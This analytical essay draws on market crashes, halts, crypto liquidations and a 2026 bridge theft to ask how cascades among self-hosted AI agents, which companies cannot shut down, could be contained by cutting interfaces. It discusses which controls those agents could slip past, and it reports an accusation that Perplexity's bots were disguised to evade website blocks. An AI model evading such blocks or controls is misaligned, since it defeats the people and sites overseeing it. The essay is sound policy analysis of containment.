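At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reported in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* that the company's program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

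High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading counted as volume, so the seller's program sold faster. Those 27,000 contracts alone would have led it to sell about 2,400 more over the next minute. Meanwhile, the value of orders to buy E-Minis fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

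Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap index futures and selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a large fund that tracks it. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that disruption was widespread within minutes.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers placed orders, and the price began to recover shortly after trading resumed, with SPY following. The fall ended because buyers came back, even though the original seller kept going. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising.

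CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports it. The pause probably helped the stock market because the futures market was so large. High-frequency traders traded 140,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, about a third of the total, so roughly $23 billion of E-Minis changed hands in those few minutes. By comparison, all US shares and funds together traded $56 billion in 20 minutes. Once futures prices stopped falling, arbitrageurs had less reason to keep selling shares.

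Many individual shares kept falling anyway. Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, used programs that paused automatically after large price moves, and staff then had to check whether the prices were real and how much the firm could lose. Many firms offered to buy fewer shares, and a significant number left the market. Customers' orders to sell at any price then matched placeholder bids as low as one cent. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. prices.

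These were extreme cases, since more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon were traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. Most securities had recovered by about 3:00. But in the shares that fell furthest, the buyers had in effect stopped trading on their own while sellers could still trade.

That month, the SEC described a remedy that the stock exchanges had proposed. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved more than 10% in five minutes, all the exchanges would simultaneously pause trading in it for five minutes.

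### Hundreds of halts in August 2015

By August 24, 2015, US exchanges had a broader version of these pauses that also covered funds. The E-Mini had already fallen 5% before the stock market opened that Monday, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 to 9:30. This time the pause didn't end the fall. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but was back above its opening price by 9:40. The 2010 pause had interrupted a brief shortage of buyers, whereas in 2015 many sellers were waiting for the stock market to open, and trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times normal in the first few minutes.

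The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

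An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the basket of shares it holds. If the fund is cheaper than the basket, an arbitrageur buys the fund and sells the shares, which brings the two prices together. Suppose a basket was worth $100 on Friday. Half of it has opened 5% lower and is now worth $47.50. The other half hasn't opened and could be down 5% to 20%, which would make it worth between $40 and $47.50. The whole basket is therefore worth between $87.50 and $95. An arbitrageur who wants to avoid a loss won't pay more than $87.50 for the fund, even if the basket turns out to be worth $95.

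Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings on the morning of August 24, as SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Halting the funds didn't always help. One market participant quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* thought five minutes was too short for the prices of the shares they held to settle, so some funds resumed trading and quickly halted again.

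The late openings can't explain everything. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, also swung widely, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Buyers and sellers had placed far fewer orders than usual near the current price. For exchange-traded products, these orders were down more than 90%, which would have made prices jump even without any halts.

The partial opening also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index would have stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes. But the published index used prices only from each share's home exchange, so it counted unopened NYSE shares at Friday's price. It fell only 5.2%, while SPY and the actual value of the shares it holds were both down about 8%. NYSE later proposed using the number of halted securities as a trigger.

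On-chain lending protocols, which use market prices to decide when to liquidate loans, could have the same problem if companies halted the large crypto exchanges. A price feed that kept using the exchanges' last prices would not reflect any further fall, just as the index did not. A feed that switched to the remaining trading pools would track the fall, but a few large sales in a small pool could trigger liquidations that would not have happened with the exchanges open.

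### October 2025, with no general halt

On October 10, 2025, tariff news set off the largest day of forced sales recorded in crypto. The sales were mostly in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price with borrowed money.

The usual estimate of total liquidations is about $19 billion. *$3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds*, by the data vendor Amberdata, counts $9.89 billion by 03:00 UTC the next morning. But Proof of Talk reports that the Financial Stability Institute considers $19 billion a minimum, because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second. *Where does the criticality live?* points out that Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation files, so outsiders can't determine its actual total.

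The on-chain exchange Hyperliquid publishes every forced sale, but estimates of its share of the $19 billion in forced sales during the flash crash range from about a tenth to a little over half. *Inside the $19B Flash Crash*, by insights4vc, puts Hyperliquid's total at over $10 billion, the most of any exchange. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) gives $2.1 billion over 12 minutes. The lower figure may leave out ordinary liquidations, because it is close to the $2.05 billion that *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found for one emergency procedure alone.

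Forced selling doesn't seem to have lasted longer on the on-chain exchange Hyperliquid than elsewhere. Garcia Seuma found that $960 million of forced sales reached its order book between October 9 and 11, and 67% of that total came in the half hour of heavy selling described earlier. According to Amberdata, 70% of liquidations across crypto derivatives markets happened within 40 minutes. The two measures aren't identical, but comparing them gives no sign that Hyperliquid kept the cascade going.

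### How exchanges took sales off the market

The emergency procedure is called automatic deleveraging, which *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes as a last resort that makes winning traders bear losses under a published rule. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on bitcoin rising. A 10% fall uses up the $1,000. If the exchange can't close the position until bitcoin is down 13%, the exchange is short by $300. It first uses its insurance fund. If that isn't enough, it closes the position of someone who bet on a fall, at a price that makes that trader pay for the shortfall.

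Binance chooses these traders by their profit and leverage. Outsiders can't audit each of Binance's decisions but can reconstruct Hyperliquid's in detail, according to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026). *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* reports that Hyperliquid took $704.6 million from winning traders to cover a shortfall of $304.5 million, more than twice what it needed.

Deleveraging can slow a cascade because the exchange matches a forced sale with a forced purchase, and neither reaches the order book. It can also spread losses. If a trader owns bitcoin and has bet against it as insurance, the exchange can close that bet in the middle of a crash, and the trader may then sell the bitcoin.

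Hyperliquid's reserve, which takes over failing positions, had a larger effect on sales at the worst moment. At 21:19 UTC, the exchange force-sold $641 million in one minute, but the reserve took $576 million of that, so only a tenth reached the order book. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a reserve would have stronger feedback, but hasn't tested this on other exchanges. A market that stays open can still limit forced sales if its developers wrote the rules and somebody funded the reserve beforehand.

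### Outages and wrong prices

Centralized exchanges had technical trouble too. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that orders at the best available bitcoin prices shrank by more than 90% on some major exchanges. Frozen screens also kept some traders from managing their positions or moving money between exchanges. Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* reports that transfers at Binance slowed from 21:18 UTC while trading and liquidations continued. This kind of partial halt is particularly harmful because customers can't easily add collateral, but the exchange can still sell their positions.

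Binance also mispriced three tokens that customers used as collateral. One of them, USDe, should be worth about a dollar but fell to 65 cents there. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from a law firm, explains that the price used for liquidations came from a single source instead of an index of several exchanges. Datawallet, a secondary source, dates these faults to between 21:36 and 22:15, after the 40-minute period that Amberdata describes. If those times are right, the faulty prices hurt people who had pledged the tokens but can't have started the cascade. Binance later reimbursed customers $283 million.

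On-chain lending held up well. NYDIG's *End the Term "Peg" for Stablecoins* reports that Aave, the largest lending protocol, liquidated $180 million of collateral, or 0.25% of the assets on its platform. NYDIG is otherwise harshly critical of on-chain finance, which makes its account more credible. Aave's borrowers must deposit more than they borrow, while traders in perpetual futures can bet many times their deposit.

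### Does trading move when one venue stops?

When only part of a market stops, some trading moves to the parts that are still open, but these episodes don't show how much. In August 2015, NYSE-listed shares traded on other exchanges before NYSE opened them. Many of those trades would have taken place elsewhere on an ordinary day, so not all of them moved because NYSE hadn't opened.

A clearer example is May 2010, when many firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves began sending most or all of them to the public exchanges. This added sell orders to the open market without adding the money those firms would have used to buy. A halt of company-run crypto exchanges could affect pools in the same way. Suppose exchanges handle 90% of all selling and pools 10%. If only a tenth of the exchanges' selling moved to the pools, the pools would have to absorb 19% of the original total,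 nearly twice as much as before.

How much trading can move from a halted exchange to a pool depends on who holds the assets. A trader with ether in a private wallet can trade in a pool within seconds, but a customer whose ether is on the halted exchange can't. The slow transfers of October 2025 therefore probably kept some sellers out of the pools, but they would have kept buyers out too.

Stopping every exchange at once avoids most of the problem with a partial halt. US exchanges did this four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time. Even then, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found significant differences in when the exchanges reopened.

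### Do traders sell early when they expect a halt?

Traders who fear getting stuck may sell before a halt, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect and disagree about whether it happens. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears the threshold for a halt, and found support for it in market data. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* looked at 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges and found instead that trading gradually slowed near the threshold, and that prices turned back up before halts triggered by a fall.

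Observers also disagree about the March 2020 halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy saw prices fall faster as they approached the threshold for a halt. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The Golub Center's observation is weak evidence for a magnet effect because it covers only days with a halt, when prices were already falling fast. But WFE isn't neutral, because it represents the exchanges that run the halts.

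Traders can still sell other things when a European interruption stops trading in one share, but not when an American halt stops the whole market. A magnet effect should therefore be stronger for market-wide halts, though these are rare, so there is little data on them.

The evidence on what happens after a halt is also mixed. In March 2020, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened just after trading resumed. But people also bought more, especially of the shares that had fallen most. On three of the four days with halts, the market stayed near the 7% threshold for most of the rest of the day, but on March 16 it later fell almost twice as far.

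If companies announced in advance when they would halt agents, the agents on company accounts would have the strongest reason to sell early. An agent that expected a 50% chance of a halt, and a 6% loss if the halt kept it from selling, would accept a price up to 3% lower to sell immediately. A self-hosted agent that could still trade through a pool after the halt began would have less reason to hurry.

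### What rescuers could do in those markets

In all three episodes, people at known companies could correct mistakes. After the crash of May 2010, the exchanges agreed to cancel the 20,000 extreme trades. Binance could pay customers back because it knew who they were. If agents had made the same trades in a pool, no one could have canceled them, and a company that wanted to compensate the people who lost money would have had to find out who owned the wallets.

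The markets also had reference prices that people could return to. In 2010, market makers could check their data and see that a large company wasn't worth a penny a share. Someone pricing a summary of social-media posts has only other sellers' prices to go by, and those could be wrong in the same way.

Hyperliquid is the closest of these examples to a market that no company can halt, but in March 2025 its validators voted to remove a token from trading and close the open positions in it, after a trader manipulated the price. So its operators had ways to intervene that October, even though trading continued.

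The halts of 2010 and 2015 also paused trading on venues without shutting down the participants. A firm that wanted to buy E-Minis could place its order during the five-second pause in 2010 and trade as soon as the pause ended. If companies instead cut off the agents they serve, the buyers among those agents can't do the same.

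## Can a cascade be contained by cutting connections instead of halting every agent?

Cutting connections can protect the wider economy from failing agents that nobody can switch off, if someone cuts the right ones early enough. It doesn't stop the agents on the other side from failing. In past emergencies, people have usually cut connections too late to prevent the first large loss but in time to prevent some later ones, and they have often trapped customers who had nothing to do with the problem.

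### Two groups of agents

Suppose group A contains agents that depend on companies and group B contains self-hosted agents. In this invented example, each failure in A causes an average of 0.9 more failures in A and 0.5 in B. Each failure in B causes an average of 0.6 more in B and 0.5 in A.

A cascade confined to either group would die out, since each failure there causes fewer than one more. Together the groups are less safe. If 57 agents in A and 43 in B have just failed, then in the next round

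new failures in A = 0.9 × 57 + 0.5 × 43 ≈ 73

new failures in B = 0.5 × 57 + 0.6 × 43 ≈ 54

So 100 failures have led to 127. The split between the groups has hardly changed, so the following round grows at the same rate. If *a* and *b* are the numbers within each group and *c* is the number that cross in each direction, the combined reproduction number is

(*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 + √(((*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)² + *c*²) = 0.75 + √(0.15² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.27

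Now suppose someone cuts every link between the groups just after the first 100 failures, without halting any agents. The 57 failures in A lead to about 513 more before the cascade there dies out, and the 43 in B lead to about 65 more. Waiting ten more rounds to make the cut would multiply these figures by about 11.

The cut doesn't have to be complete. The cascade shrinks as long as

(crossings from A to B) × (crossings from B to A) < (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04

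so it would be enough to reduce both crossing numbers from 0.5 to just under 0.2. Because the formula multiplies them, closing one direction completely also works, even if the other stays open.

If each failure in B causes 1.1 more in B instead of 0.6, the combined number is 1.51. Cutting the links still protects A, but failures keep spreading in B until there are no agents left to affect. If even a few failures still crossed into A, they could then do a lot of damage. For example, if 1,000 agents in B failed and 2% of those failures caused one in A, 20 failures would cross into A. Each would lead to ten failures there, counting itself, or 200 in total.

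Some evidence from AI teams suggests that connections matter this much. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, concludes that a group's resistance to cascades depends on how its agents are connected, not on how accurate each one is. It cites tests in which teams that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable, while decentralized teams absorbed local errors. However, those agents were making medical decisions rather than trading.

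### The connections to the wider economy

An interface is a connection through which money, data or orders pass between two groups of agents or markets. The table lists the main interfaces between self-hosted agents and everyone else. Except for the bridges, the times are rough estimates, measured from when someone decides to act.

| Interface | Who can close it | How fast | What still gets through |
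|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | The exchange, by suspending deposits, withdrawals or trading | Minutes | Trades in pools and direct payments |
| Cross-chain bridges, which let people move tokens between blockchains | Whoever holds the keys to pause the bridge | 38 and 46 minutes after the main loss in two thefts | Other bridges, and tokens that have already crossed |
| Price feeds, which report market prices to smart contracts | The feed's operator, or the people who run the lending protocol that uses it | Minutes, or days if members have to vote | Prices in pools, which anyone can read |
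| Merchants' payment endpoints, the web addresses where they accept payment | The merchant, or its facilitator | Seconds to minutes | Purchases from other merchants |
| Web gateways, which screen visitors to websites | Companies such as Cloudflare | Seconds to minutes | Agents that pass for people, and direct connections |
| Account credentials, such as passwords and API keys | The company that issued them | Seconds to minutes | Anything that doesn't need an account |

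Allen and colleagues cite US Treasury guidance from 2013 as an example of how regulation focuses on exchanges. The guidance classifies businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it.

Price changes are the hardest thing to stop from spreading between markets. Suppose self-hosted agents sell a lot of ether in a pool on the blockchain, and every exchange has suspended deposits and withdrawals but still allows trading. A bot that already has dollars on the blockchain and ether on an exchange can buy cheap ether in the pool and sell the ether it holds on the exchange. The exchange's price falls although no ether has moved between the two markets. This can continue until the bot runs out of dollars on the blockchain or ether on the exchange.

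### Two bridges closed during thefts

A faulty upgrade in August 2024 let people withdraw money without permission from the Ronin bridge, which connects Ethereum to a blockchain for games. *CuEVM* (2026), a paper about software for running smart contracts on graphics chips, gives the timeline. About 12 seconds after the fault appeared, an attacker used it to take $34. About 49 minutes later, a refined version of the attack took 3,996 ETH, worth about $10 million. The operators paused the bridge 38 minutes after that.

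The bridge also had a daily limit of 4,000 ETH, so the attacker could have taken almost no more ether that day even if nobody had noticed the attack. The theft totaled just over $12 million.

The attack on Kelp DAO's bridge on April 18, 2026 was much larger. Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited, and the bridge let people use rsETH on other networks. The bridge needed only one verifier to approve a transfer, and that verifier approved a forged one. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026), the bridge released 116,500 rsETH to the attacker at 17:35 UTC, and Kelp paused its contracts at 18:21. The attacker tried at 18:26 and 18:28 to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $100 million, but both attempts failed, and Kelp would probably have lost that money too if it had paused the contracts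 ten minutes later.

But when Kelp closed one interface, losses were already passing through another, because much of the stolen rsETH had reached the lending protocol Aave. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) describes how the attacker split the tokens among seven addresses within minutes, deposited 89,567 of them as collateral and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all in ether. Aave's emergency team began freezing rsETH at about 19:00, 85 minutes after the theft.

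### A run on a lender that nobody had hacked

Aave's contracts worked as designed, but its depositors feared that the rsETH behind those loans was worthless. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026) reports that they withdrew about $9 billion more than they deposited over the next two days. A lender that has lent out its deposits can't repay everyone at once, so each depositor has a reason to leave before the others. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) traces the theory of such runs to Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model of banks, in which deposit insurance can prevent runs. Aave had only a reserve fund too small to cover the possible losses. Soon almost all the ether in its pools on five networks was lent out, with less than $20 left on each.

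Closing an interface can stop borrowers from repaying loans or adding collateral. Aave's freeze on rsETH partly avoided this problem by blocking new deposits and new loans while still letting borrowers repay and liquidators close failing loans. The freeze is close to the one-way cut in the two-group example, because a repayment doesn't spread the failure.

Even so, the empty reserves made liquidations harder. A liquidator who closed a loan backed by ether could no longer collect the ether, only a claim on ether that Aave had lent to somebody else. Aave calculated that if ether's price halved, about $1 billion of other debt on the five networks would need liquidating.

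Aave later froze ether as well, at about 02:00 UTC on April 20 according to its report, or at 02:28 on April 19 according to Blockchain News. By either time, the reserves had been empty for hours. Blockchain News counts $1.56 billion in lost liquidity in the hour before the rsETH freeze and another $1.1 billion before the ether freeze. It says the ether freeze was followed by slower withdrawals but also limited the new deposits that could have refilled the reserves.

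According to ForkLog, several projects besides Aave also suspended services as a precaution while they waited to learn more. On Aave's forum, a depositor who apparently had no rsETH asked when the ether they had deposited on Base would be released.

Another person on Aave's forum argued against reopening, because each withdrawal leaves fewer depositors to share the loss. A $100 million loss is 10% of $1 billion in deposits, but 20% of what remains if half is withdrawn first. Bots can also watch for each repayment and withdraw the money before an ordinary customer notices. So people who did nothing wrong can be hurt whether an exit stays closed or reopens.

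### Where the money went next

Most of the ether that the attacker borrowed on the secondary network Arbitrum was still there when the network's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, intervened. The council moved 30,766 ETH into a frozen wallet, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). A post on Aave's forum gives the time of the transfer as 03:35 UTC on April 21, 58 hours after the theft. Ether has no issuer that can freeze it, but this case shows that a secondary network's operators can sometimes freeze ether held on their network.

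The attackers soon used other routes. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that by later the same day they had moved $1.5 million from Ethereum into bitcoin through THORChain, a decentralized swap service, and sent another $78,000 through a service called Umbra. These sums were about 2% of the amount frozen, but they show how quickly someone can switch to a route that is still open.

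The closures were more useful for recovering money than for stopping the run on Aave. According to an estimate in a proposal to Aave's members on Goverland, a voting site, the freezes and planned liquidations would cover about 54% of the shortfall. Most of that money could take weeks to become available. A freeze after 58 hours can still help the victims of a theft, but a market cascade would probably be over by then.

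### When customers can't withdraw

Companies that hold customers' crypto have often suspended withdrawals when they ran short of money. The crypto lender Celsius did so on June 12, 2022 and filed for bankruptcy a month later. The exchange FTX stopped withdrawals on November 8 of that year and filed for bankruptcy three days later. Genesis, a lending firm with about $175 million stuck at FTX, suspended its own customers' withdrawals the following week. Stopping withdrawals ended the run on FTX but left firms that needed their money back short of money too.

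*Vault as a credit instrument* cites a study of 492,000 Celsius depositors that compares their behavior before and after the freeze. But it warns that Celsius behaved more like a bank than an on-chain lender, partly because Celsius had no automatic liquidations. A self-hosted agent with money in an on-chain protocol might therefore behave differently from those depositors.

Failures can also spread from the ordinary economy to agents. Silicon Valley Bank held part of the reserves behind USDC when it collapsed in March 2023. *Tracing Stablecoin Contagion during the USDC Depeg* (2026) dates USDC's loss of its one-dollar value to March 9–13, with the recovery beginning after regulators intervened on March 12. Coinbase paused conversions of USDC into dollars that weekend because banks were closed, so its customers had to wait or sell USDC for less than a dollar. A self-hosted agent that had to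 spend its USDC that weekend could have lost money because of a bank it had never used.

A queue is less drastic than a suspension. *Axient* (2026), a proposal for a lending protocol, simulates depositors who ask for 40% of the lenders' money at once. If half the money is out on loan, they get it immediately. If 95% is on loan, the typical wait is 19 days. The wait depends on how long the simulated loans last, so it isn't a forecast for any real lender. A queue gives everyone time to find out how large the losses are, but an agent that needs its money within the hour to save another loan is no better off than under a suspension.

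### Blocking automated traffic

Websites and networks can also refuse traffic from agents. Amazon's block on Meta's shopping agent protects only Amazon's store, while a company such as Cloudflare could block agents from many websites at once if it could recognize them. Blocks therefore work best on agents that identify themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of getting around websites' blocks by making its bots look like an ordinary browser and changing their network addresses. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had mistaken another service's traffic for Perplexity's.

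The bridge theft led LayerZero, the messaging network Kelp's bridge used, to ban applications from relying on a single verifier. According to Coin360, which reports Kelp's side of its dispute with LayerZero, 47% of the application contracts on LayerZero used that arrangement, and more than 1,200 applications had the same minimal security. Enforcing such a ban during an emergency would have cut off many services that had done nothing wrong, so it makes more sense as a rule that applications have time to prepare for.

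### How open should the boundary be?

Researchers have considered building a boundary in advance instead of closing interfaces one by one in an emergency. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto use the term "permeability" for how much an agent economy and the outside world can affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone designing it, and warn that a crash among agents could then spread to the real economy.

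They don't recommend sealing agents off, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, and a completely impermeable economy "would be useless". One of their suggestions is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight where agents exchange it for ordinary money. A crash would then hit the agents' currency first. Self-hosted agents that trade in ether already have something like a separate currency, but it insulates other people poorly because millions of them own ether too.

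Tomašev and colleagues also explain why a boundary is hard to build. Its permeability depends on everyone's choices, so no single company or government controls it. A merchant that turned agents away would lose sales to one that accepted them, so each merchant has a reason to accept agents even if all merchants would be safer turning them away.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the gates in more detail. Agents would get outside data only through approved connections, and people would check what agents do before it affects the real world. The paper calls the main difficulty the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel it uses to do so can also spread a failure. The researchers concede that agents could produce more work than people can check.

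They would also divide the market into smaller ones and monitor the traffic between them. In an emergency, operators could first raise fees or limit requests in one smaller market, and pause all non-essential activity only if that failed. The two-group example supports starting with mild measures, since reducing the crossings can be enough.

These proposals work poorly for self-hosted agents, for the same reason that Dean Ball's identifiers do. The market would admit only agents linked to a verified legal owner, but unregistered agents could still trade with one another outside it.

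Denton suggests a two-tier financial system that restricts only agents, without changing people's access to money. He also expects human and agent activity to become harder to tell apart. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) similarly describes people, agents, robots and software protocols carrying out economic activity together. If an agent prepares a trade and its owner approves it with one click, it is unclear which tier the trade belongs in. Limits on particular activities, such as large transfers through a bridge, avoid this problem because they apply to everyone.

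*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. It proposes that agents should own assets and make contracts as people's economic peers, in one global market that anyone can join. Agents could trade more freely, but if the market had no internal boundaries, people would have nowhere to cut it in an emergency.

Most of the tools for enforcing a boundary aren't ready either. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that containing an agent means looking at the network around it, but finds that firewalls between agents aren't mature enough to use with confidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents from several organizations work together, no single organization has authority over the whole system. The organizations would have to agree beforehand on who can cut which connections.

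### Who decides, and how quickly?

Kelp responded in 46 minutes, which was fairly quick for people but much too slow to stop a theft that took one transaction. In Aave's *rsETH incident* thread (2026), a forum member complained that the protocol's emergency team works "on human timelines" and asked for software that could halt withdrawals by itself.

Whether software should do this depends on what a false alarm would cost. An automatic closure is worthwhile if

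chance that the alarm is real × loss prevented > chance that it is false × cost of a false closure

Kelp's pause prevented a loss of about $100 million. If an unnecessary hour-long pause of the bridge would have cost its users $1 million, which is a guess, an automatic pause would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 50 was real. But in a lending market, a false alarm could start the run that the freeze was meant to prevent, because depositors who see the market freeze may fear losses and rush to withdraw as soon as it reopens.

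*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade or payment. A one-hour delay on large bridge withdrawals would have given Kelp time to cancel the forged transfer. But a delay on every payment would hold up a borrower who needs to add collateral within minutes. Delaying only unusually large transfers out of a bridge would avoid most of that harm, although an attacker could split a theft into smaller transfers unless the bridge also had a daily limit like Ronin's.

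### Connections also carry help

Cutting connections can increase the total loss even when it protects one group. *Axient* compares two simulated lending pools. Lenders in at least one pool lost money in 1.82% of runs when each pool had its own reserve, compared with 1.12% when the pools shared one, because the shared money could go wherever it was needed. However, with a shared reserve, a bad loss in one pool could use up the other's protection.

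Aave faced a similar choice over the missing rsETH. If every holder shared the loss, each token would lose about 15% of its value, and Aave estimated that it would have $124 million in debts that borrowers' collateral no longer covered. If only holders on the secondary networks bore the loss, their tokens would lose about 74%, and the uncovered debt would rise to $230 million. Spreading the loss reduces the uncovered debt because each borrower has pledged somewhat more than they owe, so the extra collateral of more borrowers absorbs part of the loss.

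Isolating the loss would have left Aave's main market on Ethereum unharmed. But Aave's ether lenders on the secondary network Mantle would have faced a shortfall of 71%, compared with under 10% if everyone had shared the loss. Lenders on Ethereum would therefore have had good reason to favor isolation, while those on Mantle would have had good reason to oppose it. The same conflict would arise between companies and the owners of self-hosted agents, except that the companies could cut off the agents without asking their owners.

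### An outside economy that needs no interface

Closing interfaces has no effect on agents that never use them. If self-hosted agents could buy everything they needed from one another, including data and computing power, and pay in ether, their trade could continue even if companies closed every exchange, gateway and payment endpoint. Such an economy doesn't exist yet, since agents still seem to buy mostly from ordinary companies.

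Losing this control would matter less than it seems, because an economy with few connections to ours has few ways to harm it. In the two-group example, if nothing crosses between the groups, A is safe however badly B fails, unless both own the same asset, such as ether. Agents that sold a lot of ether quickly would lower its price for everyone.
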